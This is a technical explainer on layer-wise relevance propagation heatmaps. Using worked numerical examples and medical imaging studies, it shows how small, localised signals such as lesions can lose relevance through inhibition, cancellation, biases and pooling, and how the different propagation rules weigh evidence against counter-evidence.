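# How relevance-based attribution methods can lose small, localised signals

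## How relevance propagation assigns a prediction to its inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It starts from the score the network gives to a class, such as "tumour", and divides that score backward through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel of the input image has a share, called its relevance. A heatmap shows the relevances as colours on top of the image, and readers mostly take the strong colours to mark the places the network relied on.

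Relevance heatmaps are harder to interpret when the feature is small. For example, a chest X-ray 224 pixels on a side might contain a nodule about ten pixels across. A classifier correctly gives the image a high score for "nodule", but the heatmap has only a faint tint over the nodule and stronger colour along the ribs and the edge of the heart. The network may have made little use of the nodule and reached the right answer from something else in the image. Or it may have used the nodule, but the relevance calculation lost that signal while working back to the input. Both cases look alike on the heatmap, and telling them apart requires knowing how relevance is calculated.

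*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for neural networks and for an older family of image classifiers that work from counts of small local patterns. Fraunhofer HHI, one of the institutes behind the method, lists later extensions to recurrent networks, one-class support vector machines and clustering on its page *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. Much of the applied work is medical. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses LRP to colour tissue slides pixel by pixel, *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging* covers it among the methods for MRI classifiers, and *Combining 3D skeleton data and deep convolutional neural network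 for balance assessment* applies it to assessing people's balance as they walk.

### What the network computes

A neural network consists of neurons in layers. Each neuron takes the outputs, or activations, of neurons in the layer below and multiplies each one by a weight, a number that training has set. It adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The usual function in image networks is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative sum into zero. For a neuron $j$ with inputs $i$:

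$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = \max(0, z_j)$$

The product $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$. Positive (excitatory) contributions raise the neuron's sum, and negative (inhibitory) ones lower it. A ReLU's output is never negative, so the sign of a contribution between two hidden layers depends only on the weight.

The top layer has one neuron for each class, and each neuron's sum is the score for its class. Most classifiers then turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. LRP normally skips this step and divides the raw score among the pixels. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, a study of how people walk, also leaves out softmax.

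Most neurons in an image network connect to only a small window of the layer below, typically three positions by three, and the layer applies the same weights at every position in the image. This operation is called a convolution. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. The field widens with depth, from three pixels across after one such layer to five after two and seven after three. Pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small block, make it widen faster.

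Researchers often test explanation methods on VGG-16, an image classifier. It has 16 layers and 138 million weights, according to Samek, Arras and colleagues in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, and takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. Calculated from the network's convolutions and pooling steps, a unit's receptive field is 40 pixels wide after the seventh convolution and 196 pixels wide after the thirteenth and last. A nodule ten pixels wide fills about a quarter of one per cent of the 196-pixel field, and everything around it in that field can contribute to the same sum.

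### The basic rule

LRP begins at the output neuron, whose relevance equals the class score. A propagation rule then fixes how each neuron's relevance divides among its inputs. The simplest rule goes by the name LRP-0 and uses the contributions themselves:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

The fraction is input $i$'s share of the total input to neuron $j$. Multiplying it by $R_j$ gives the relevance that $i$ gets from $j$, and the outer sum adds up what $i$ gets from all the neurons it feeds. Other rules change the fraction. The method repeats this step down to the pixels.

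Each neuron passes its relevance to the layer below in fractions that add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevances of the pixels add up to the class score. This property is called conservation. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare it to current in an electrical circuit, where the current entering each junction equals the current leaving it.

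Conservation is a rather weak guarantee, because a heatmap's relevance can add up exactly to the model's score and still be in the wrong places. Bach and colleagues give a formula that satisfies conservation but makes no sense. It splits a linear model's output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. The shares add up exactly, but every input gets the same sign as the output, including inputs whose contributions had the opposite sign. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can meet.

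A neuron with three inputs, one of them inhibitory, shows how LRP-0 handles conflicting evidence. Suppose the neuron has no bias and the layers above have given it a relevance of 1.

| Input | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Relevance received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 4 | −2 | −8 | −4 |
| Sum | | | 2 | 1 |

Input A receives three times the neuron's relevance because the rule divides A's contribution of 6 by the net sum of 2. C receives negative relevance that offsets the excess, so the column still adds up to 1. Whenever a neuron with a positive sum has an inhibitory input, its excitatory inputs together receive more than the neuron's total relevance.

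The shares become more extreme as the sum approaches zero. If C contributed −9.9 instead of −8, the sum would be 0.1 and A's share would be sixty times the neuron's relevance. Bach and colleagues saw that the shares have no upper bound and proposed adding a small constant to the denominator. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) addresses the same problem of huge contributions producing an output near zero. Its method avoids dividing by small numbers, but it conserves relevance only up to a constant factor.

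### What the biases absorb

The neuron in the table had no bias, and real neurons nearly always have one. Bach and colleagues put the bias into the denominator, so that each contribution is a fraction of the full sum $z_j$. The inputs of neuron $j$ then receive

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right)$$

where $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the part of $j$'s relevance that goes to input $i$. With a bias of +2, the neuron in the table has a sum of 4, its inputs receive 1.5, 1 and −2, and half of its relevance stays with the bias. A bias of −1 works in the other direction: the sum falls to 1 and the inputs together receive 2, twice what the neuron held. A bias can thus absorb relevance or inject it. This is why *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of the field, states conservation only for networks without bias terms, and why Samek and colleagues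 write it with an "approximately equal" sign.

One remedy is to spread the bias's share evenly over the inputs, which restores the total but gives pixels relevance that doesn't reflect their own contributions. Another is to treat each bias as an extra input with a constant value of 1 and report its relevance separately. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) do this for VGG-16 in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. Under LRP-0, the biases receive an average of 92% of the class score across 200 photographs, and the pixels together receive the other 8%.

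That 8% is a net figure, though. Half of the relevance in the pixel maps was negative and largely cancelled out the positive half, so individual pixels can hold a great deal of relevance even when their total is small. Still, a heatmap of pixels alone leaves out a large part of what produced the score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) tries to include that part by also drawing maps from the biases of every layer. The combined map outlined the object satisfactorily, which no single layer's biases did.

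### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same result as the much simpler method of multiplying each pixel's value by the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel. This gradient is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes slightly.

The proof goes down the network one layer at a time. Write $f$ for the class score and $g_j$ for its gradient with respect to the activation of neuron $j$. At the output the relevance is $f$ and the gradient is 1, so relevance equals activation times gradient there. Now suppose that $R_j = a_j g_j$ holds for every neuron in some layer. An active ReLU neuron has $a_j = z_j$, so the activation cancels against the denominator of the rule:

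$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, a_j g_j = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\, g_j = a_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}$$

An inactive neuron has zero activation and zero relevance, and the gradient through it is zero, so it contributes nothing to either calculation. The equality therefore holds one layer further down and, layer by layer, down to the pixels.

We can check this with the table. The neuron has an activation of 2 and a relevance of 1, so its gradient is 0.5. For input A, the product of activation, weight and gradient is 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3, as before. This calculation doesn't use the net sum. If C's inhibition grows while the gradient stays at 0.5, A's share of the neuron's relevance rises, but that relevance falls proportionally, so A still gets 3. Once the inhibition reaches 10, the sum is zero, the neuron switches off, and A gets nothing through it.

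*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) made this argument for piecewise linear networks, including those with max-pooling, provided that the biases are included in the denominator and the small stabilising constant goes to zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) stated it more generally. Where the gradient uses the slope of the nonlinear function, LRP uses the function's output divided by its input. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. For other functions they can differ widely. At an input of 2, the hyperbolic tangent has a slope of about 0.07 and a ratio of about 0.48.

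So the equivalence between LRP-0 and gradient times input holds for one family of networks. Gibaru and Nyiri also tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image classifier with smooth activation functions and layers that rescale their inputs, and found a rank correlation of only 0.12 between the two.

Where the equivalence holds, LRP-0 has the weaknesses of the gradient, which jumps whenever a ReLU switches on or off. Gibaru and Nyiri altered 40 photographs with invisible noise that was far too faint to meaningfully change the VGG-16 score. The noise switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs on or off and changed which value was largest in 2,785 pooling windows. The typical LRP-0 map changed by only 1.5%, but maps from the three other propagation rules in the test changed by about 0.1% or less.

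### Positive, negative and zero relevance

Positive relevance marks input content that raised the score being explained, and negative relevance marks content that lowered it. Samek and colleagues give the example of a classifier for urban scenes, where buildings, cars and pedestrians would have positive relevance and trees or wild animals negative relevance. Bach and colleagues show the same effect in an older pattern-counting classifier that they trained to detect polygons. Pixels near polygons had positive relevance, pixels near circles had weakly negative relevance, and pixels far from any shape had relevance close to zero.

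The sign of a pixel's relevance is specific to a class. LRP produces a separate map for each possible class, as *What is relevant in a text document?* explains for words in a text, and a pixel can be positive on several maps. For example, if a patch of tissue adds 2 to the score for "malignant" and 5 to the score for "benign", it is positive on the "malignant" map even though it shifts the decision towards "benign".

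Relevance can also change sign as it propagates back towards the inputs. Input C in the table received −4 because it inhibited a neuron that supported the class. If C is itself a neuron with an inhibitory input, that input receives positive relevance because it reduced C's activation, which was lowering the class score. Red on a heatmap therefore marks both content that supports the class directly and content that only suppresses evidence against it.

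Zero is the hardest relevance value to interpret because it can have several causes. The network may have ignored the pixel, or the pixel may have received positive relevance from some neurons and negative relevance from others, which cancelled out. LRP-0 also assigns zero relevance to any pixel whose value is zero, whatever its weights, because its contribution is zero. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) calls this "an obvious sign of bias", meaning a slant in the explanation, and recommends special rules for the input layer. If black has the value zero, LRP-0 gives no relevance to the black pixels of a dark lesion, even where their darkness is the reason for the score.

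Bach and colleagues divide every map by its largest absolute value before colouring it, so a pixel's colour shows only how strong it is relative to the strongest pixel in the same image. An image that does not contain the class still gets the full range of colour, and the strongest colours may then lie on noise. To avoid this, Bach and colleagues suggest scaling a whole set of images together. A region's colour also does not show its total relevance. If all hundred pixels of the nodule had the maximum value of 1 and every other pixel in the X-ray had 0.01, a reader would notice only the nodule, but it would hold about a sixth of the relevance.

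## How inhibition from the surround reduces a small signal's relevance

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease in MRI brain scans and argued that the healthy tissue around a small lesion could make the lesion fade from a heatmap. Tissue that looks healthy may lower the Alzheimer's score, since it is more typical of healthy people. Neurons deeper in the network have receptive fields that take in more of this tissue, so a neuron that responds to a small affected spot may also receive inhibition from the tissue around the spot. When LRP works back through that neuron, the spot would get less relevance than the same spot in neutral surroundings.

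Böhle and colleagues inferred this from the structure of such networks and did not claim to have measured it. It holds for some propagation rules and some neurons but not for others, as a network small enough to calculate by hand can show.

### A lesion and a hundred surround pixels

The example network has 101 inputs, one for the lesion and 100 for the pixels around it (the surround). The inputs feed two ReLU neurons without biases, J and K, and the output is the sum of their activations.

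| Neuron | From the lesion | From each surround pixel | From the whole surround | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | +6 | −0.05 | −5 | 1 |
| K | 0 | +0.08 | +8 | 8 |

J is a lesion detector inhibited by healthy surroundings. K responds only to the surround and represents anything else in the image that supports the class. The score is 1 + 8 = 9.

LRP-0 gives J a relevance of 1 and K a relevance of 8. The lesion contributes six times J's net sum, so it receives 6. Each surround pixel receives −0.05 from J and +0.08 from K, a net of 0.03 per pixel and 3 for the whole surround. The total is 9, as conservation requires.

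The surround cancelled five sixths of the lesion's input to J, but the lesion still has a relevance of 6. As with input A in the three-input neuron earlier, the amount of inhibition doesn't change this relevance. J's activation would be 4 at −0.02 per surround pixel and 0.1 at −0.059, and the lesion would receive 6 in both cases. Under LRP-0, inhibition that leaves the neuron active does not by itself erase a lesion's relevance.

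Stronger inhibition instead lowers the surround's total relevance, from 6 at −0.02 per pixel to 2.1 at −0.059. This makes the lesion stand out more, as long as J stays active. However, a reader would not see the inhibition in the heatmap, because K's +0.08 outweighs J's −0.05 and leaves every surround pixel with a small positive relevance.

### When the neuron switches off

If the lesion contributes 4.9 instead of 6, J's sum is −0.1 and the ReLU turns it into zero. The score is now 8, all from K. J has no relevance to pass back, so the lesion gets none, and each surround pixel gets 0.08. This happens under any rule that divides relevance according to contributions, because a neuron with zero activation contributes nothing to the layer above.

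At a strength of 5.1, J has an activation of 0.1 and LRP-0 gives the lesion a relevance of 5.1. Between the two strengths, the score rises by only 0.1, from 8 to 8.1, but the lesion's relevance rises from zero to most of the map's total. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that, however small the change in the input, the size of such a jump under LRP-0 depends on the contributions that cancel at the neuron. They also prove that the changes in relevance add up to zero over all the inputs. Here, the lesion gains 5 at the threshold and the surround loses 5.

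Below the threshold, the map and the score are the same for a lesion of strength 4.9, a lesion of strength 2 and no lesion. The unchanged score matters for whether an empty map is an error. A real network usually has many neurons that respond to the same lesion but receive different amounts of inhibition. These neurons switch off at different lesion strengths, so a weakening lesion loses its LRP-0 relevance in several steps.

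### The surviving share

Some propagation rules divide a neuron's relevance only among its excitatory inputs, in proportion to their contributions. J has a relevance of 1 and one excitatory input, the lesion, which therefore receives 1. Under LRP-0 it received 6. The difference is J's surviving share, its net input divided by its excitatory input:

$$s_j = \frac{z_j}{z_j^+}, \qquad z_j^+ = \sum_i \max(0, z_{ij})$$

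For J this is 1/6. A negative bias lowers the surviving share in the same way as an inhibitory input.

Gibaru and Nyiri show that the surviving share enters the calculation once at every layer. To see why, write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times a factor $c_j$, the relevance it holds per unit of activation. An active ReLU neuron without a bias has $a_j = z_j = s_j z_j^+$, so the excitatory total in the denominator cancels and the surviving share remains:

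$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}\, a_j c_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}^+\, s_j\, c_j$$

Here $z_{ij}^+$ and $w_{ij}^+$ are the contribution and the weight where they are positive, and zero elsewhere. The sum on the right is the factor $c_i$ for the layer below, where the same step repeats. An input's relevance is therefore its value times a sum over all excitatory paths to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the surviving shares along it. Under LRP-0, the denominator is the net sum, so the surviving shares drop out.

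The table compares the two ways of dividing J's relevance as the lesion gets stronger.

| Lesion's contribution to J | J's activation | Surviving share | Lesion's relevance, LRP-0 | Lesion's relevance, excitatory inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.17 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |

With excitatory inputs only, the lesion's relevance falls gradually as the lesion weakens, without a jump at the threshold. But relevance falls much faster than the lesion's strength. A lesion of strength 6 is 40% weaker than one of strength 10 and has 80% less relevance.

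Böhle and colleagues mostly used a rule of this kind, preferring it because it highlights all positive contributions "irrespective of their surroundings". In the example, however, the lesion would receive a relevance of 6 in a neutral surround but receives 1 in an inhibitory one. The rule gives the surround no negative relevance because it leaves inhibitory inputs out of the division, but those inputs have already reduced J's activation, so J has less relevance to pass on.

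The surviving shares multiply across layers. Suppose J reaches the output through another neuron, P, with a weight of 1, and P also receives −0.5 from elsewhere in the image. P then has an activation of 0.5 and a surviving share of 1/2. The lesion receives 6 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 0.5, although LRP-0 would still assign it 6.

Low surviving shares are probably common. A neuron with a three-by-three window across 64 filters has 576 inputs. If each input contributes +1 or −1 at random with equal probability, then when the neuron is active it has on average about 298 excitatory inputs and 278 inhibitory ones, so its surviving share is around 6%. Training makes the weights less random, and a trained neuron may have a higher surviving share for the patterns it responds to most strongly.

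A low surviving share makes a lesion fainter on the map only if competing paths have higher shares. Conservation ties the total relevance to the score, so a reduction that affects every path equally lowers the score but leaves the proportions unchanged. In the example, the lesion supplies 6 of the 14 units of excitatory input to J and K, or 43%, but receives only 1 of the 9 units of relevance, or 11%, because J has strong inhibition and K has none. If inhibition also reduced K to a sixth of its excitatory input, the score would be 2.33 and the lesion would still receive 1 unit, or 43%. Over five layers, a path with a surviving share of 0.5 at each neuron ends up with about a nineteenth of the relevance of a path with 0.9, if their weights and input values are equal.

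Some older image networks also inhibit by division, using local renormalisation layers. These layers divide each neuron's activation by a quantity that grows with the squared activations of its neighbours, so strong neighbours shrink a weak signal. If the explanation passes relevance through this layer unchanged, the neuron receives only the relevance of its shrunken output. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) instead credited the neuron with roughly the output it would have had without its neighbours and gave the neighbours negative relevance. They tested both treatments on small photographs by replacing the most relevant pixels first and recording how fast the network's score fell. With a rule close to LRP-0, accounting for the neighbours slightly reduced the area under the score curve, from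 37.10 to 35.47, where lower is better.

### Sums across neurons

A lesion can also lose relevance when every neuron is active and the rule is LRP-0. Suppose the example also has a neuron M that responds to even, healthy-looking texture and supports the class. M receives +5 from the surround and −4 from the lesion, because the lesion breaks up the texture. Its net sum is 1, which raises the score to 10. The lesion now receives relevance of +6 through J and −4 through M, for a total of 2, and the surround receives the other 8.

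If the lesion contributed −6 to M and the surround +7, the lesion would have a relevance of exactly zero, even though both neurons would respond strongly to it.

Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) describe this cancellation in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, using a small network of their own in which a neuron that receives a large positive share of relevance from one neuron above and a large negative share from another ends up with almost none. They also demonstrate it in VGG-16 on a photograph of a dog. One backward pass used only positive contributions and another only negative ones, and both put their relevance in the same places on the dog. In the combined map, much of that relevance cancelled out, leaving a mixture of adjacent positive and negative specks.

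Nam and colleagues regard this as a defect, because the neuron plays a major part in the activations above it and should have high relevance. Whether it is a defect depends on what relevance is supposed to measure. If the lesion in the example becomes 1% stronger, J gains 0.06, M loses 0.04, and the score rises by 0.02, which is 1% of 2. The relevance of 2 therefore correctly describes how small changes in the lesion's strength affect the score, but it is a poor guide to how strongly the network responded to the lesion. Nam and colleagues wanted to measure that response, so their method ranks neurons by the size of their contributions, regardless of sign.

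Relevance can cancel in the same way after it has reached the pixels. In the LRP-0 maps that Gibaru and Nyiri made for VGG-16, positive and negative values alternate from one pixel to the next. When they added up the relevance in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the values largely cancelled, and ranking the patches by their totals predicted the effect of blurring them hardly better than a random ranking did. A small lesion is about the size of such a patch, so adding up the relevance inside its outline can lose a signal that is still visible in the individual pixels.

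### Why wide receptive fields make losses more likely

The example connects J directly to the whole surround. In a convolutional network, input from most of the surround reaches a neuron through intermediate layers, so inhibition happens in stages. Pixels next to the lesion can inhibit the lesion's signal in the first layers, and more distant tissue can do so in later ones. At each stage, a neuron may switch off or pass on only part of its excitatory input.

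The network of Böhle and colleagues has four convolutional layers with filters three voxels wide, each followed by pooling over two or three voxels, and its scans have a resolution of one millimetre. With pooling windows that do not overlap, these sizes imply that the receptive field of a neuron in the fourth convolutional layer is a cube 54 millimetres wide. An affected spot ten millimetres across fills less than one per cent of that cube.

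A small increase in the width of a neuron's field can switch the neuron off. If J's field were a tenth wider in both directions, its surround would have 121 pixels instead of 100. At −0.05 each, they would contribute −6.05, and J would switch off. With 110 pixels, J would still be active, but its surviving share would be one twelfth instead of one sixth. The effect is larger in a three-dimensional scan because the surround grows with the cube of the width.

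Wide receptive fields also overlap, which makes cancellation across neurons more likely. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) defines the projective field as the set of neurons that receive a given neuron's output. After three layers of three-by-three filters, a single pixel can affect neurons at 49 positions, with one neuron per filter at each position. A lesion that reaches more neurons is more likely to inhibit some of them, as it inhibits M.

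These calculations assume that every surround pixel counts as much in a wide field as in a narrow one, which is not generally true. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how the influence on a neuron varies across its receptive field. They used the gradient of the neuron's output with respect to each pixel and gave the name effective receptive field to the region where this influence is not negligible. (The paper on projective fields uses the same term for the entire area that can possibly affect a neuron, which Luo and colleagues call the theoretical receptive field.)

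Pixels in the middle of the field have more influence because more paths lead from them to the neuron. Take three layers of filters three pixels wide, in one dimension and with all weights equal to one. The field is seven pixels wide, and the numbers of paths from its pixels to the neuron are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. With more layers, the pattern approaches a Gaussian bell curve, whose standard deviation for $n$ layers of filters $k$ pixels wide is

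$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

Going from three layers to twelve doubles the effective field from 1.4 to 2.8 pixels, while the theoretical field widens from 7 to 25. The effective field therefore grows with the square root of depth, and its share of the theoretical field shrinks.

Training widens the effective receptive field again. Luo and colleagues trained a network to label street scenes pixel by pixel. Its top neurons had a theoretical field of 505 by 505 pixels, but their effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards. A round lesion ten pixels across would cover only about 0.4% of the wider effective field, which still leaves a large surround to inhibit the neuron.

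The bell shape also favours some small lesions. A convolutional layer repeats each neuron across the image, so some copy usually has the lesion near the centre of its receptive field, where the lesion has the most influence and distant tissue has little. In copies centred further away, the lesion has little influence, and healthy tissue nearer the centre can outweigh it.

This evidence shows how large the surround's influence is, but not whether it is positive or negative. Luo and colleagues derived the bell curve for positive weights and used variance to analyse random weights. They left a full analysis of negative weights to future work, though they found that the results held reasonably well for networks that have them. A large effective field shows that the surround can affect the neuron, but telling whether it inhibits the neuron requires looking at the surround's contributions.

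A neuron with a wide receptive field does not necessarily average everything in it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) points out that neurons in late layers can have receptive fields as large as the whole image and still respond to a much smaller pattern. To find that pattern, the paper's method starts the backward pass at the neuron's own activation instead of at the class score. Such a neuron can preserve the signal from a small lesion very well if its weights for the rest of the field are close to zero.

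### Faint lesions without inhibition

A lesion can look faint for reasons other than inhibition. The most common is probably dilution, in which many weakly excitatory pixels together hold most of the relevance. If we remove the surround's inhibition from the example, J has an activation of 6. If K also receives 0.08 from each of 10,000 pixels instead of 100, the score is 806 and the lesion contributes less than 1% of it. But the lesion still has its full relevance of 6, which is 75 times that of any surround pixel, and J's surviving share is 1. The lesion would appear as a bright spot on the heatmap and would look unimportant only in a comparison of regional totals.

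When Böhle and colleagues added up relevance by brain region, the totals mostly followed the size of the region, so they divided each total by the number of voxels and called the result relevance density. This corrects for dilution, but it can't restore relevance that inhibition has removed. In the original example, where only excitatory inputs receive relevance, the lesion's density is 1 before and after any such correction, but it would be 6 in a neutral surround.

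Relevance is also lost when an input's value is zero, because no rule based on contributions gives such an input any relevance. Suppose the lesion is a black pixel with value 0 where healthy tissue would have value 1, and J detects it with a weight of −6 and a bias of +6. A healthy pixel cancels the bias, so J stays inactive. With the lesion, the bias remains, so J's sum is again 6 − 5 = 1. But LRP-0 now assigns the 6 to the bias and zero to the lesion. If black had value 1 and white had value 0, an equivalent J would have a weight of +6 and no bias, and the lesion would get 6 again. The network would compute the same function in both cases, so the lesion loses its relevance because of how the image encodes brightness.

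Max-pooling can also remove a lesion's relevance. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes how the neuron with the largest value in a pooling window receives all the relevance and the others get none. If a lesion produces a value of 6 and the edge of a rib in the same window produces 6.1, all the relevance goes to the rib. If the lesion were slightly stronger, it would all go to the lesion. Gibaru and Nyiri show that relevance can jump like this under every rule they study when a different neuron becomes the largest, even under rules that stay continuous where a ReLU switches on. In VGG-16, neighbouring positions in the last pooling window are 16 pixels apart, so a jump there can move relevance by more than the width of a ten-pixel nodule.

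### Small area and low strength

Böhle and colleagues connect the loss of small signals with early disease, because Alzheimer's disease can affect the brain in a highly localised way, especially in its early stages. But a small signal is not always an early one. A focal signal, such as a dense calcification a few pixels wide, occupies a small area but can be very strong. An early signal is a weak sign of a condition at its beginning and can be widespread, such as a slight thinning of the whole cortex. Multiple sclerosis often produces focal lesions that are not necessarily early. In *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI*, the heatmaps of four correctly classified patients often gave lesions away from the fluid-filled ventricles no relevance or negative relevance.

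The two properties affect J differently. Suppose J's field has 101 positions, and the layer below has already separated abnormal positions, which excite J, from healthy ones, which contribute −0.05 each.

| Signal | Abnormal positions | Excitation | Inhibition | J's sum | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and strong | 1 at +6 | 6 | −5 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Small and weaker | 1 at +3 | 3 | −5 | −2 | none (silent) |
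| Wide and weak | 60 at +0.1 | 6 | −2.05 | 3.95 | 0.66 |
| Wide and very weak | 60 at +0.03 | 1.8 | −2.05 | −0.25 | none (silent) |

A weaker signal excites J less and, if weak enough, silences it at either size. A small signal also leaves more healthy positions to inhibit J. The wide, weak signal is sixty times weaker at each position than the small, strong one, but it supplies the same excitation and loses much less of it to inhibition.

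On a heatmap, though, the wide signal may be harder to see than the small lesion. If J's relevance goes only to its excitatory inputs, each of the wide signal's sixty positions receives about 0.07, while the lesion's single position receives 1. Healthy pixels that still get 0.08 each from K would look slightly brighter than the wide signal, even though the wide signal holds almost four times as much relevance in total as the lesion.

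## How the propagation rules weigh evidence against counter-evidence

In the example network, the lesion detector J has a relevance of 1 and receives +6 from the lesion and −5 from the surround. LRP-0 gives the lesion a relevance of 6, while a rule that uses only excitatory inputs gives it 1. Both maps add up to the score of 9, so conservation is not a basis for choosing between them. The other common rules give results between these two.

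| Rule | Lesion | Surround, through J | Surround, through K | Surround, total | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −5 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 3 | −2.5 | 7.11 | 4.61 | 1.39 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 3 | −2 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Alpha-2-beta-1 | 2 | −1 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| z+ (excitatory inputs only) | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Every rule in the table except epsilon passes on exactly J's relevance of 1, but the rules make up that total differently, as 6 − 5, 3 − 2, 2 − 1 or 1 − 0. The more positive relevance they assign to the excitatory side, the more negative relevance they must assign to the inhibitory side to keep the total at 1.

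### Changing the denominator

The epsilon rule adds a constant to the denominator of LRP-0, with the same sign as the neuron's sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that the constant ε is there to prevent division by zero and to reduce the effect of weak and noisy contributions. The constant takes a share of the relevance as if it were another input, but passes nothing further down, so that share disappears from the map. With ε = 1, J loses half of its relevance because its sum is only 1, while K, with a sum of 8, loses a ninth.

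The loss depends only on the size of the sum. A neuron with an excitatory input of 1 and no inhibition would also lose half, so the epsilon rule treats a weakly stimulated neuron and a strongly inhibited one alike. Here ε = 1, which is unusually large, to make the effect visible. With ε = 0.01, the lesion would get 5.94, almost as much as under LRP-0. But any positive ε removes the jump in relevance where J switches on. J's relevance goes to zero there while the denominator does not, so the lesion's relevance goes to zero too.

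The gamma rule increases every excitatory contribution by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} \left(z_{i'j} + \gamma z_{i'j}^+\right)}\, R_j$$

With γ = 0.25, the lesion's 6 becomes 7.5 and J's sum becomes 2.5, so the lesion gets a relevance of 3 and the surround gets −2. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* describes gamma as the usual choice for the lower layers, where the explanation should be smoother because it is close to the map people see.

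In the table, the lesion gets the same relevance under the epsilon and gamma rules. With these two settings it would do so however strong the lesion was, but the match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. Epsilon discards some of the remaining relevance, whereas gamma conserves the total by making the surround's relevance less negative.

### Dividing excitation and inhibition separately

The alpha-beta rule divides the relevance twice, once among the excitatory inputs and once among the inhibitory ones:

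$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Here $z_{ij}^-$ is the contribution where it is negative and zero elsewhere, and $z_j^-$ is the sum of these contributions. Alpha-2-beta-1 has α = 2 and β = 1, so the excitatory inputs together receive 2 times the neuron's relevance and the inhibitory inputs together receive −1 times the neuron's relevance. Some papers, including those by Kohlbrenner and colleagues and by Gibaru and Nyiri, put a plus sign before β and require α + β = 1, so the same rule has β = −1 there.

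Montavon and colleagues call the second part "counter-relevance" and say it goes to lower neurons in proportion to their inhibitory effect. This is true within a single neuron, where an input that inhibits twice as strongly gets twice as much. But the total counter-relevance isn't proportional to the total inhibition. J always sends minus its own relevance to the surround, and stronger inhibition makes J's relevance smaller. The surround gets −1 through J when the inhibition is 5, −3 when it is 3, and almost −6 when it is 0.001. So a surround that hardly affects J looks more strongly opposed to the class than one that nearly switches J off. LRP-0 would assign −5, −3 and −0.001 in these three cases.

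Montavon and colleagues recommend alpha-2-beta-1 when a map should include negative relevance or is too diffuse, since a non-zero β makes maps sparser. They report that it worked well on CaffeNet, a fairly shallow image classifier, but that α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. One likely reason is that alpha-2-beta-1 amplifies relevance. A neuron passes down two positive units and one negative unit for each unit it receives, so the total absolute relevance can triple at every layer, though much of it cancels where positive and negative relevance reach the same lower neuron. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, Gibaru and Nyiri found that the absolute relevance typically grew to 21 times the score.

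### Why the z+ rule still subtracts inhibition

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the second term of the alpha-beta rule, which handles negative contributions. The result is the z+ rule, which Böhle and colleagues mostly used in their work on Alzheimer's disease. If the score is positive, the map contains no negative relevance, although inhibition has already reduced the relevance that a neuron can pass on.

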